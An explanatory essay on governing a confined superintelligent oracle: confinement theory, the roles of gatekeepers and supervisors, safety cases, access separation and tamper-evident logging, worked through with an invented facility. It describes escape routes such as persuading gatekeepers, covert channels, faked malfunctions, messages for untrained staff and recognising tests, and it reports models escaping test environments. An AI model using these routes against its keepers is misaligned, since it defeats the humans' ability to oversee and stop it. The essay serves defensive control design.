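# Governing a confined superintelligence: access, gatekeepers and who supervises them

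## Confinement, its gatekeepers and the problem of supervising them

AI confinement means running an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its keepers have approved. It is also called containment or boxing, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three terms as synonyms. In the simplest arrangement, the AI runs on computers with no connection to any outside network, and people type in questions and read the replies. Most of the literature concerns the confinement of a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field of thought. Its makers might be unable to tell whether its goals were compatible with human interests. Confinement would let them study it, and perhaps use it, before they had to trust it.

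Confining an AI requires people in three roles. Operators run or question the AI day to day but cannot widen its access. Gatekeepers can pass its output to the outside world, give it more access, or release it. Supervisors check the gatekeepers and can overrule or remove them. Deciding who holds these jobs, and under what rules, is a governance problem, separate from the computer security problem of making the confinement strong.

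### The confinement problem

The term "confinement" comes from computer security. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program that handles a customer's data from passing the data to anyone else. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) applied the question to AI. Its "AI confinement problem" is how to keep an AI in an environment where it can exchange information with the outside, by open or hidden routes, only if a "confinement authority" has authorised the exchange. An AI that gets round this restriction has escaped. A hidden route, or covert channel, is anything that can carry a signal but wasn't built to, such as the time a computation takes to finish.

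The definition of confinement depends on the confinement authority, the body that sets the rules and decides which exchanges to allow. Read literally, the definition counts an exchange as an escape only if the authority has not authorised it. If a superintelligence persuades the authority to connect it to the internet, no escape has taken place by this definition. A facility could therefore meet the definition and still fail completely to contain the AI. Technical work on containers leaves the same gap. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), which deals with artificial general intelligence (AI at or above the human level across most tasks), offers the container as a mechanism and leaves developers to decide whom the AI may talk to.

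The keepers cannot avoid the difficulty by authorising nothing. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines a contained machine as one that leaks no classified information, either during its computation or in its outputs. If the machine were totally imprisoned in a virtual world, every fact about the real world would be classified, so it could not help with any real problem.

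The usual compromise is an oracle, an AI that may only answer questions. Oracles differ in how much information they let through. One that replies only yes or no gives its keepers at most one bit per question. One that writes a 500-word answer gives them about 3,000 bits, at the common estimate of one bit per character of English, which is ample room for an argument, a flattering remark or a design with a hidden flaw. Babcock and colleagues use the term "heavy containment" for set-ups so restrictive that the AI cannot send a message complex enough to manipulate anyone. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses several ways of controlling an oracle and concludes that an oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

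### How the idea developed

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in the 1980s that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them with rules or physical barriers and examining their results. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. At that ratio, a year of thought for the prisoner takes 32 seconds of the masters' time, and eight hours for the masters gives the prisoner about nine centuries to think.

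Keepers who control the hardware can answer the argument from speed by slowing the superintelligence down or pausing it between questions. But Vinge called mere speed "weak superhumanity" and thought strong superhumanity would differ in quality, which slowing the hardware would not change. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never reach a human insight, and a human keeper with unlimited time might likewise never see what was wrong with a superintelligence's advice.

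The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, described perfect confinement as a "leakproof singularity", in which people would create AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, watch how it behaved, and later decide whether to let it into the real world. Chalmers judged this ideal "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI must affect people to be useful, and even observing it lets information out.

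According to Chalmers, the creators would presumably keep some means of giving the AI more access, because many of its benefits would depend on that access. The AI could argue for more access by telling them which diseases it would cure and how many lives it would save. It might not even need a conversation, since a superintelligence that had studied human texts could model its observers and behave in whatever way would lead them to release it. Chalmers therefore wanted to restrict what goes in as well as what comes out, with no direct communication and no information about humanity. Developers have since given up the restriction on information about humanity almost entirely by training language models on enormous quantities of human writing.

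Chalmers wrote that a superintelligence that wants to escape "almost certainly will", and that the necessary study of human psychology would be straightforward for such a system. This pessimistic conclusion assumes that, for any set of keepers, the AI could find some message that would persuade them to release it. The only experiments Chalmers cited were the AI-box experiments, in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. The assumption may well be right, but it concerns particular keepers working under particular rules, and an organisation can change both.

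Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats confinement, or boxing, as one form of capability control, which means limiting what an AI can do. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, the other forms are incentives, deliberate weakening of the system, and tripwires that shut it down when it crosses some boundary. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes physical boxing, such as denying the AI a network connection or robot arms, from informational boxing, which limits what it learns and says. Bostrom expected none of this to hold for long. He remarks in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) that human beings are not secure systems, and a superintelligence might trick its gatekeepers. Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book, thought it neglected the simple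 remedy of cutting the AI's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. But somebody has to decide to do that, and an AI that can persuade gatekeepers to open the box might also persuade them to leave the power on.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a summary of the field that reports a general consensus that nobody can maintain confinement successfully. That consensus rests largely on arguments like Vinge's and Chalmers's, and it applies most strongly to permanent confinement. The case for temporary confinement is stronger. Chalmers thought the prospects were better for early systems, which keepers might observe for an initial period without yielding control, and he proposed lowering the barriers in stages if the systems proved benign. Babcock and colleagues likewise treat containment as a tool for testing AI while developers work on more lasting properties such as corrigibility,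 a system's readiness to let its makers find and fix its faults. On this view, the keepers need to contain a system whose abilities they do not fully know for a limited time, and then make a sound decision about whether to relax its confinement.

### Error, ambition and persuasion

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered the people in an oracle project as well as the machine. They described people as error-prone, power-hungry and open to manipulation, and said that competition worsens all three. These weaknesses call for different safeguards.

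Error is the most familiar way for gatekeepers to fail. A tired gatekeeper approves the wrong file, or an engineer leaves a test connection open over a weekend. Some errors come from shortcuts. Babcock and colleagues worry that a researcher who runs into a limitation of the container will break something critical to security to get around it. The remedies are written procedures, a second person on risky tasks, logs, rehearsals, and equipment that staff find tolerable to use. These work fairly well because a careless person usually wants the safeguard to succeed.

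Hunger for power is different, because the culprit may be the person who writes the procedures. An oracle that can answer almost anything is very valuable to whoever questions it. A director could ask it how to corner a market or win an election without ever letting the AI out of its box. Confinement doesn't protect against this, since the authority approves every exchange. It helps to check the director's power by separating the right to ask from the right to approve, giving someone independent access to the records, and making sure that somebody can dismiss the director.

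The AI may also convince a careful, honest gatekeeper that releasing it is right. That gatekeeper may feel an urgent duty to release it and may win over colleagues who have never interacted with it. Audits designed to catch self-enrichment will not detect this. Protection against persuasion has to come before the AI convinces anyone, by limiting how much of its output any one person reads, restricting the form its answers can take, or leaving the final decision to people who have had no contact with it.

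These safeguards conflict. Good procedure has more people examine each answer, and a check on power requires outsiders to read full records, but protecting readers from persuasion calls for fewer readers and shorter texts. Babcock and colleagues noted, for example, that an intrusion alarm might have to censor the details of what set it off. Otherwise, the engineer who most needs to know what the AI did would be reading material that the AI had produced.

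Competition makes matters worse. A project that fears a rival will cut its testing short and so make more mistakes. The prize for being first also increases the temptation to seize it. A gatekeeper who already believes that a less careful competitor is weeks from success will be more inclined to accept the AI's best argument for release. Vinge also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and that human rivalry would favour the more dangerous models.

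### Who checks the gatekeepers

Supervisors appointed to compensate for weak gatekeepers are also people with the same three weaknesses, so they need supervisors of their own, who need supervising in turn. This regress is much older than AI, and economists and political theorists have long studied it as the question of who guards the guardians.

In Bostrom's framework, as *Superintelligence 13* sets it out, the control problem contains two agency problems, cases where one party must get another to carry out its wishes. A sponsor has to control the developers it employs, and the developers have to control their AI. A gatekeeper is involved in both problems, because they work for the sponsor and have to control the AI. Failures of either kind look much the same to the sponsor, who cannot easily tell whether the gatekeeper gave an unexpected approval by mistake, for private reasons, or because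 they fell for an argument.

Unlike a supervisor in a bank or a police force, a supervisor who asks the gatekeeper of a confined superintelligence to justify a decision may hear the AI's own argument repeated by a trusted colleague. Each new layer of supervision therefore adds a check, but also another person for the AI to persuade. Adding layers cannot solve the problem on its own. Eventually the chain must end with someone whom nobody checks, or people lower down must check those above them, for instance if junior staff have the right to halt the system or to report their superiors to an outside body.

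These had become practical questions by late 2026, because leading companies were confining unreleased models. Earlier that year, several AI agents had gained access to the internet during the OpenAI agent cyberattacks. The confined models were not superintelligences in the sense used here, but reviewers who decide whether a model may move closer to the public are acting as gatekeepers, and someone has to check their work.

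### An invented facility

A hypothetical facility keeps one superintelligent oracle on an isolated set of computers and employs 12 operators, 5 gatekeepers and 3 supervisors. An operator asks the oracle for a cheaper way to manufacture a vaccine and receives four pages of instructions. A gatekeeper must decide whether the pages may go to an outside laboratory, and a supervisor may later review that decision.

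Even this dull transaction exposes every weakness. The gatekeeper may misread a step. The operator may have slipped in a question for a friend's company. The covering paragraph may contain a reason, perhaps even a true one, why the laboratory should let the oracle run its equipment directly. And it is possible that none of the 20 staff understands the chemistry well enough to say whether the instructions do only what the oracle claims, which is Vinge's "helpful advice" in a laboratory setting. The invented facility therefore has a series of decisions to take, the first of them before anyone switches the system on:

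1. Whether to run the oracle at all, on what evidence, and who can refuse.
2. How to divide access among the staff, and how to choose people for each job.
3. How much persuasive power to assume in the oracle, and so how much contact with it to allow each person.
4. How many of the 5 gatekeepers must agree before an answer leaves or the oracle gains more access.
5. How the 3 supervisors are to check the gatekeepers without coming to side with them.
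6. Which outside assessors and public authorities can inspect the facility and overrule its supervisors.
7. How to prevent owners, managers and staff from turning the oracle to their own purposes.
8. Who can stop the oracle, who can restart it, and what would justify relaxing its confinement.

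## Deciding whether to run the system at all

Developers train a modern AI largely by running it repeatedly and rewarding some of what it does, so a system could become superintelligent during training, weeks before anyone planned to ask it a question. Before this kind of training begins, the invented facility has to decide whether to run the system at all, and it has to revisit that decision as the system becomes more capable.

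### Whether anyone can prove confinement safe

The most ambitious argument against relying on confinement comes from the theory of computation. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that a perfect screening program is impossible. Such a program would take any program and its input data, decide whether running it would harm people, and block the run if so. The proof holds even if someone could write flawless control rules in exact code.

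The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T halts, does something that harms people. Running T is harmless because T only computes and affects nothing outside the machine, so the new program harms people exactly when T halts. A procedure that could tell whether any such program is harmful could therefore also tell whether any T halts on any I, which Turing showed is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence can run any program a general-purpose computer can run, and conclude that nobody can compute whether it is containable.

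This rules out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every program. The keepers of one particular machine don't need anything that general. They can use a checker that sometimes returns "cannot tell", and refuse to run the program when it does. This will block some harmless programs, which they may accept. They can also alter the machine to make the problem easier. For example, if the power goes off after an hour, it no longer matters whether the program would have halted in a thousand years.

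One of the paper's examples now supports the other side. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting, and no general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote the paper, about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved them all with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

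Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that, although engineers do prove safety properties of restricted kinds of program, for instance in train scheduling, a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty must take in the state of the world, and no such restriction would leave it able to do the job. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it is separate from the theorem. The proof assumes that a computation cut off from the world harms nobody. It rules out perfect prediction of which runs will do harm, and has no bearing on how well confinement holds.

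A gatekeeper who receives the vaccine instructions has to predict what following them would do, and might not understand the chemistry well enough to do so, even if every question about harm were decidable in principle. Vinge's worry that a confined system could give "helpful advice" that leads to its release is therefore a more serious objection to confinement than the theorem that harm is undecidable, and doesn't depend on it.

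### Layers of defence and a ration of questions

Engineers who cannot prove a system safe usually put several imperfect barriers around it. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, modelled this approach on nuclear power plants, which combine a reactor design that tends to be safe, active monitoring of the chain reaction, barriers against escape, and emergency measures outside the plant. The AI equivalents are a fail-safe design, limits on the system's abilities with circuit breakers that trip if it turns against its owners, isolation from the outside world, and ways to stop an AI that has escaped. Turchin collected more than 50 measures and thought that together they could give a fairly high chance of containing a human-level AI, but that they might well be too weak for a superintelligence. Turchin wanted developers to use them to keep an AI from becoming superintelligent.

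Since Turchin expected any confinement to fail eventually, the paper also recommends rationing use. If each question carries an independent chance p of disaster, the chance of getting through n questions safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per question, the chance of getting through 1,000 questions safely is about 90 per cent. If the 12 operators at the invented facility each asked ten questions a day, they would pass 1,000 on the ninth day. After 250 working days they would have asked 30,000, and the chance of having avoided disaster would be about 5 per cent.

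Keepers can get more from a limited number of questions by asking the oracle for tools they can use without it. Turchin suggests asking once for a narrow program that searches for drugs, instead of asking for drug after drug, and then running the program as often as they like. This takes fewer questions, but the answer is much longer and a flaw could be hidden in more places. The keepers can spend months checking the program, though, and formal proof can sometimes verify a narrow one.

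The arithmetic assumes that each use carries an independent risk of disaster, but a hostile superintelligence would choose when to act. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the system is hostile and able to escape confinement whenever it likes, and that otherwise it is harmless. Then the risk is one in ten at the first good opportunity and hardly rises afterwards, so limiting the number of questions barely reduces it. Turchin accepts something close to this. On the paper's rough scale, people could run an oracle with an IQ of 100 a billion times without endangering the world, while an oracle with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once.

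Layers have the same weakness. Four independent layers that each failed one time in ten would all fail together one time in 10,000. If a single argument could persuade the staff to open every layer, they would all fail together one time in ten. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats several safeguards at once. Layers and rations protect well against the keepers' own mistakes and against systems near the human level. They help against a superintelligence only if the keepers have a separate reason to think it is not hostile or cannot get through.

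### Where gatekeepers enter the path to catastrophe

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to trace a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent and then seizes control from humanity. Six conditions must all hold before the catastrophe happens, so people can prevent it by removing any one of them. The invented facility has already used up some of its chances:

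| Condition in the fault tree | Position at the invented facility |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | True, if the oracle arose that way |
| Somebody builds the starting AI | True |
| Containment fails | Depends on the computers and the 20 staff |
| Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail | Unknown |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Unknown |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | Probably true; Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive advantage |

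Barrett and Baum divide containment into limits that keep an AI from becoming superintelligent and measures that confine it if it does. They first state that containment fails if either safeguard fails, but then explain that it fails only if both do. The second version makes more sense, because an AI that never becomes superintelligent doesn't need measures built to confine a superintelligence. The operators of a facility for questioning a superintelligence have deliberately given up the first safeguard and depend entirely on the second.

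That safeguard fails if the developers never use it or if the AI escapes from it. Barrett and Baum list three ways the AI could escape. It could persuade or trick the gatekeepers, use a channel that the designers overlooked, or fake a malfunction so that the gatekeepers open the container themselves. If the AI wins over the gatekeepers, whether a catastrophe follows depends only on the nature of its goals.

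Barrett and Baum use "AI enforcement" to mean other AIs that stop the system from gaining a decisive advantage. Those AIs would have to be both able and motivated to stop it, so the keepers would need to trust them instead of the system. A human review board could act earlier, by refusing a project before it created the AI or by requiring containment as a condition. Barrett and Baum compare such boards with the US health department's review of dangerous biological research, which helps decide whether a project gets funding and what precautions it must take. They also point out that a board may misjudge the risk, miss a secret project, or have no authority in the country where the work is done.

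The tree contains no probabilities, and its only catastrophe is an AI taking control. It has no branch for a director who uses a perfectly obedient oracle to seize power, so the facility would have to add one.

### What a question is worth

An oracle that nobody consults is safe but useless, and every exchange with it reintroduces some risk, so the keepers have to decide which questions are worth the risk.

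Whether a question is worth asking depends heavily on the risk that asking it would kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per question would mean 800,000 deaths per question on average. The question about cheaper vaccine manufacture would have to save more people than that to be worth asking. At a risk of one in ten billion, the expected number of deaths would be less than one, and almost any serious medical question would be worth asking. Nobody can currently say which of these figures is closer to the real risk for a superintelligence.

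The calculation still helps in choosing which questions to ask. A few questions probably account for most of the benefit, and Turchin thought that most real-world tasks do not need general AI. The facility could list its questions in advance, remove any that a weaker system could answer, and ask only the rest. If it cannot produce such a list, it has no good reason to start the project.

The risk and the benefit also fall on different people. The owner would profit from the vaccine, while everyone would share the danger. This is a reason to give somebody else the power to refuse permission to run the system, however careful the owner is.

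### What a safety case contains

The usual proposal is that whoever holds that power should judge a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A case starts from one main claim about a particular system in a particular setting, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the system does not run if reviewers find a flaw in the case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should be able to explain why their system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

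*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that a system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A facility confining a superintelligence could hardly argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. Relying on AI advisers means showing that the advisers are trustworthy, which is the same problem again. The facility would have to argue mainly that its control measures would work, with whatever evidence it could find that the system is trustworthy.

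In September 2026 OpenAI published early guidelines for such documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operational guidelines, and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model has acted against its developers' intentions. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the details:

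- **Technical safeguards.** Developers check training data and reward systems for flaws that would teach bad behaviour, and track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts to them. They harden the sealed environments and the infrastructure underneath, have people attack both continually, and keep tamper-proof records of what the model did. Monitors watch for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the run pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.
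- **Operational guidelines.** Someone from outside the training team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, among them the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run answers personally for the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
- **Investigations.** After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by experiment, for example by removing one element of the training and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings when the investigation ends.

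OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and does not claim that it can produce them yet. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft maker can bend a wing until it breaks and then build the same wing again, but an AI developer's next model differs from the one it tested. This difference would be greatest with a superintelligence, since nearly all the evidence available beforehand would come from weaker systems.

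The new guidelines let a single unconvinced reviewer veto a run. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, leaders who wanted to go ahead could overrule their advisers. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a fresh review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August the company had already held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment.

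But everyone with a veto works for the company. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) that two employees told executives security was inadequate months before OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. A veto would have helped only if the person holding it had heard the warning and been willing to delay the release.

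Staff need to feel safe writing dissent reports. In October 2026 three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, including a former co-leader of its safety cases programme, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the handling of their dismissal has left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a disputed story, but any organisation that counts dissent among its safeguards should have to show that people can dissent and keep their jobs.

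### A safety case for the invented facility

The main claim might be that the facility can put 200 listed questions to its oracle over six months at an acceptably small risk to the public. The number and the period are as invented as the facility. Most of the supporting claims concern people:

| Heading | Claim | Evidence a reviewer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The case covers this version of the oracle and these 200 questions, and then lapses | The list, and a counter that staff cannot reset |
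| Need | No weaker system can answer the questions | Records of attempts with weaker systems |
| Abilities | The oracle's skill at persuasion and intrusion is no greater than the safeguards assume | Tests on the oracle's predecessors |
| Container | The oracle can send nothing out except through the approved channel | Attacks by outside testers |
| Answers | Staff release only what experts can check without relying on the oracle's explanation | Trials with deliberately flawed answers |
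| Operators | The 12 operators cannot widen access or release an answer, even if all of them want to | Rehearsals in which they try |
| Gatekeepers | The oracle cannot persuade enough of the 5 gatekeepers to release it | Experiments with weaker persuaders |
| Supervisors | The 3 supervisors see every decision, can reverse it, and lose nothing by doing so | Contracts, and a record of reversals |
| Warnings | Any of the 20 staff can take a warning past the director to someone able to stop the system | Earlier warnings and what came of them |
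| Directors and owners | Nobody can question the oracle off the record | Logs that outsiders hold |
| Stopping | Staff can shut the system down in time | Timed drills |
| Dissent | A named critic has made the best case against running it, and the team has answered | The report and the reply |

The evidence for these claims is very uneven. Outside testers can attack the container directly, but nobody can test the gatekeepers against a superintelligent persuader until one exists, and by then the test would be as dangerous as real use. Tests of the oracle's abilities are also doubtful if its predecessors could detect that they were being tested. A reviewer who took the table seriously would probably reject the claim about gatekeepers as it stands. The facility could then abandon the project, or redesign the work so that the case no longer needed the claim, for instance by keeping answers too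 short to contain an argument.

The staff are also poor judges of whether to begin, because all 20, including the supervisors, would lose their jobs if the project were refused. The director should therefore write the case for starting but have no part in approving it, and at least one of the people with the power to refuse should come from an outside body that gains nothing from the project. A single refusal should be enough to prevent the start. People may die of diseases that the oracle could have cured if the project is wrongly refused, but the refusers can change their decision the next year, while a wrongful start may be impossible to undo.

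### The option of not building it

Many people think no such case could succeed and nobody should build the system. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Some members of the US Congress have since proposed a legal ban.

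One reason to abstain is that the evidence about people is weak. Another is that once the system exists, someone can steal it, and its owners will face constant pressure to use it more freely. An organisation that has spent billions on a machine will find it very hard to leave it switched off. Narrower systems could deliver many of the benefits. Turchin's conclusion also supports abstaining, since he treats confinement as a way to prevent superintelligence and sees little hope of holding one.

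The standard reply, that a rival would build the system anyway with fewer safeguards, works only if running the careful project changes what the rival does. Suppose the facility's oracle would carry a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and there is an even chance that a rival will build one carrying a 20 per cent risk. If the facility abstains, the overall risk is 10 per cent. Going ahead lowers the risk to 5 per cent if it somehow stops the rival, but raises it to about 14.5 per cent if the rival is just as likely to build as before.

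It is hard to see how a confined oracle would stop a rival. Barrett and Baum's AI enforcement could do it, but an AI that restrains other AIs has to act on the world, and this one is only allowed to answer questions. The argument from rivals therefore soon becomes an argument for letting the oracle out. The argument is stronger if it claims only that the oracle's answers might help researchers find better safety methods, which they could give to the rival to bring that 20 per cent down. For this to work, the facility would have to ask mostly about safety and publish what it learned.

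Developers feel pressure to keep up with competitors, whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone loses ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post. OpenAI proposes common thresholds, with every developer showing that its safeguards are adequate before it crosses the next one. The company has not specified where the threshold would lie or how a developer would pass. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies in mind, and that agreement might be difficult.

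Common rules would also deal with a problem that no single careful laboratory can solve. If five laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging their own system safe, and they err independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead by mistake is 41 per cent. A ban or a shared threshold takes the decision away from the most optimistic laboratory, provided that somebody can detect cheating.

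The hypothetical facility could require its safety case to support any claim that a rival makes it necessary to run the system. A director who made that claim would have to name the rival, show that it is close to building a similar system and careless about safety, and explain how 200 answers from a sealed room would make it less dangerous.

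## Dividing access and choosing the people who get it

The invented facility's safety case includes a claim that its 12 operators could not release an answer or widen the oracle's access, even if they all wanted to. To make that true, the facility has to list every power anyone could have over the oracle and decide who gets each one. It then has to choose people who will not misuse their powers, which is much harder to do reliably.

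### Powers to keep apart

The eight powers that matter most are asking the oracle questions, reading its raw output, releasing an answer, approving wider access, changing the hardware, copying the model, editing the logs, and deciding who holds the other seven. Organisations easily overlook the last, because it usually belongs to system administrators, whom nobody thinks of as powerful. Edward Snowden, who took a huge number of secret documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, had administrator access. The agency's director then announced that administrators would have to work in pairs on sensitive tasks and that their number would be cut by about 90 per cent.

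Cutting access back in this way follows the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Every user and program should have only the access needed for the job. An engineer replacing a cooling fan doesn't need to read the oracle's output, and permission to open the cabinet can expire the same day. The principle limits the damage from mistakes and stolen passwords as well as from malice.

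Least privilege does not deal with two powers that are each necessary but dangerous in the same hands. For that, organisations use separation of duties, which means splitting a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. A bank, for example, does not let the clerk who adds new suppliers also approve payments to them. Eight powers make 28 possible pairs, and these are the ones the facility should worry about:

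- Asking questions and reading raw output. Together they allow a private conversation with the oracle, which would suit a director with a scheme and would also suit a persuasive AI.
- Reading raw output and either releasing answers or approving wider access. Someone who had just read the oracle's argument could act on it.
- Approving wider access and changing the hardware. One person could make the decision and carry it out before anyone else knew.
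- Changing the hardware and copying the model. One person could attach a disk, fill it and leave.
- Editing the logs or handing out roles, combined with anything else. An editor can hide what they did, and someone who hands out roles can take the rest for themselves.

### Access at the invented facility

The facility could keep these powers apart by dividing its 12 operators into six questioners, three readers and three engineers. The readers see everything the oracle writes and put each answer into a fixed form, leaving out anything the questioner did not ask for. The gatekeepers judge that edited version.

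| Power | Questioners (6) | Readers (3) | Engineers (3) | Gatekeepers (5) | Supervisors (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Yes, from the agreed list | No | No | No | No |
| Read raw output | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Release an answer | No | No | No | Yes | Can reverse the decision beforehand |
| Approve wider access | No | No | No | Yes | Can refuse |
| Change the hardware | No | No | Only with a supervisor present | No | No |
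| Copy the model | No | No | No | No | No |
| Read the logs | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Edit the logs | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hand out roles | No | No | No | No | Can confirm or reject the director's choice |

Nobody can copy the model. A project of 200 questions over six months does not need a second copy, and losing the oracle to a hardware failure is better than losing track of a duplicate. The table does not specify how many of the 5 gatekeepers must approve a release, which is the k in k-of-n approval.

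The engineers are the weak point in the claim about the 12 operators, because anyone who can open the cabinet can plug in a cable. So a supervisor has to be in the room whenever an engineer works on the machine. The supervisor must also understand the work, because someone who can't tell a network card from a power supply could watch an engineer install a network card without recognizing it.

The arrangement is slow because a gatekeeper must release each answer about vaccine manufacture before the questioner sees it. A follow-up question may take days, and a reader will be tempted to pass on what the oracle wrote in conversation. Babcock and colleagues worry about researchers who break a container to get around its limitations, and that worry applies to rules as well as to software. Staffing is also tight. If one reader is ill and another is on leave, the third reads everything, and a manager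 will suggest borrowing a gatekeeper for the week. The facility should instead stop asking questions until a reader returns. It should also never promote a reader to gatekeeper, since readers have spent months reading the oracle's arguments.

Some people with access are not in the table. Babcock and colleagues want designers to look for places where an AI could leave messages for untrained personnel, and to warn people near the machine about actions that are unexpectedly risky. An electrician who sees an instruction on a status screen may follow it. The facility can keep all displays out of the machine room and have someone escort every visitor.

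### Logs that the people logged cannot alter

A supervisor can check who used which power only if the log is accurate. Engineers run the machines where the log would normally be stored, so it has to be sent over a one-way link to storage they cannot access, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones.

Cryptography can expose tampering if the storage fails to prevent it. Software computes a short fingerprint of each entry and includes it in the next one. If someone alters an old entry, its new fingerprint won't match the one stored in the following entry. An insider could hide this by recomputing every later fingerprint, so an outside body should receive the latest one every hour or so. The fingerprints in a rewritten log would then not match the outside body's copy, which nobody at the facility can change.

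The supervisors' version of the log can list only who asked what, how long the reply was, who edited it and who approved it, so that supervisors don't read the oracle's words. The full text can go into a sealed record that investigators open only when they have a reason to.

Even an accurate log contains only what its designers thought to record, and staff who work around a monitoring system every day learn what it misses. At the trial of a Google engineer accused of stealing AI secrets for ventures in China, prosecutors said the engineer had moved more than 14,000 files to a personal account over a year. They said the engineer avoided the company's monitoring by first pasting text and diagrams into an ordinary note-taking program, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*.

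### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well AI companies protect their models starts from five security levels that the research organisation RAND (2024) proposed after interviewing more than 30 experts. The levels concern theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that contain its abilities. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its owner's restrictions. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

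| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it adds on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, a log of access, basic training |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Logs of all sensitive actions, drills for staff; insiders remain outside the threat model |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider threat programme, fewer people with access, joint approval of sensitive actions, test attacks that include insiders |
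| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Logs protected in hardware, occasional tests of employees' integrity, vetting of investors |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret material |

An organisation can therefore reach the second level without any plan for its own staff, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. The experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity most. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. That dispute doesn't apply to the invented facility, which has only 20 staff and serves no customers.

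It also avoids a dispute about limiting how fast data can leave the machines. The model's weights take up terabytes, while 200 answers of 500 words each come to about 600,000 bits, less than a ten-millionth of one terabyte, so nobody could steal the model through the answers. A limit that prevents theft does little against persuasion, though, because a single answer is long enough for an argument.

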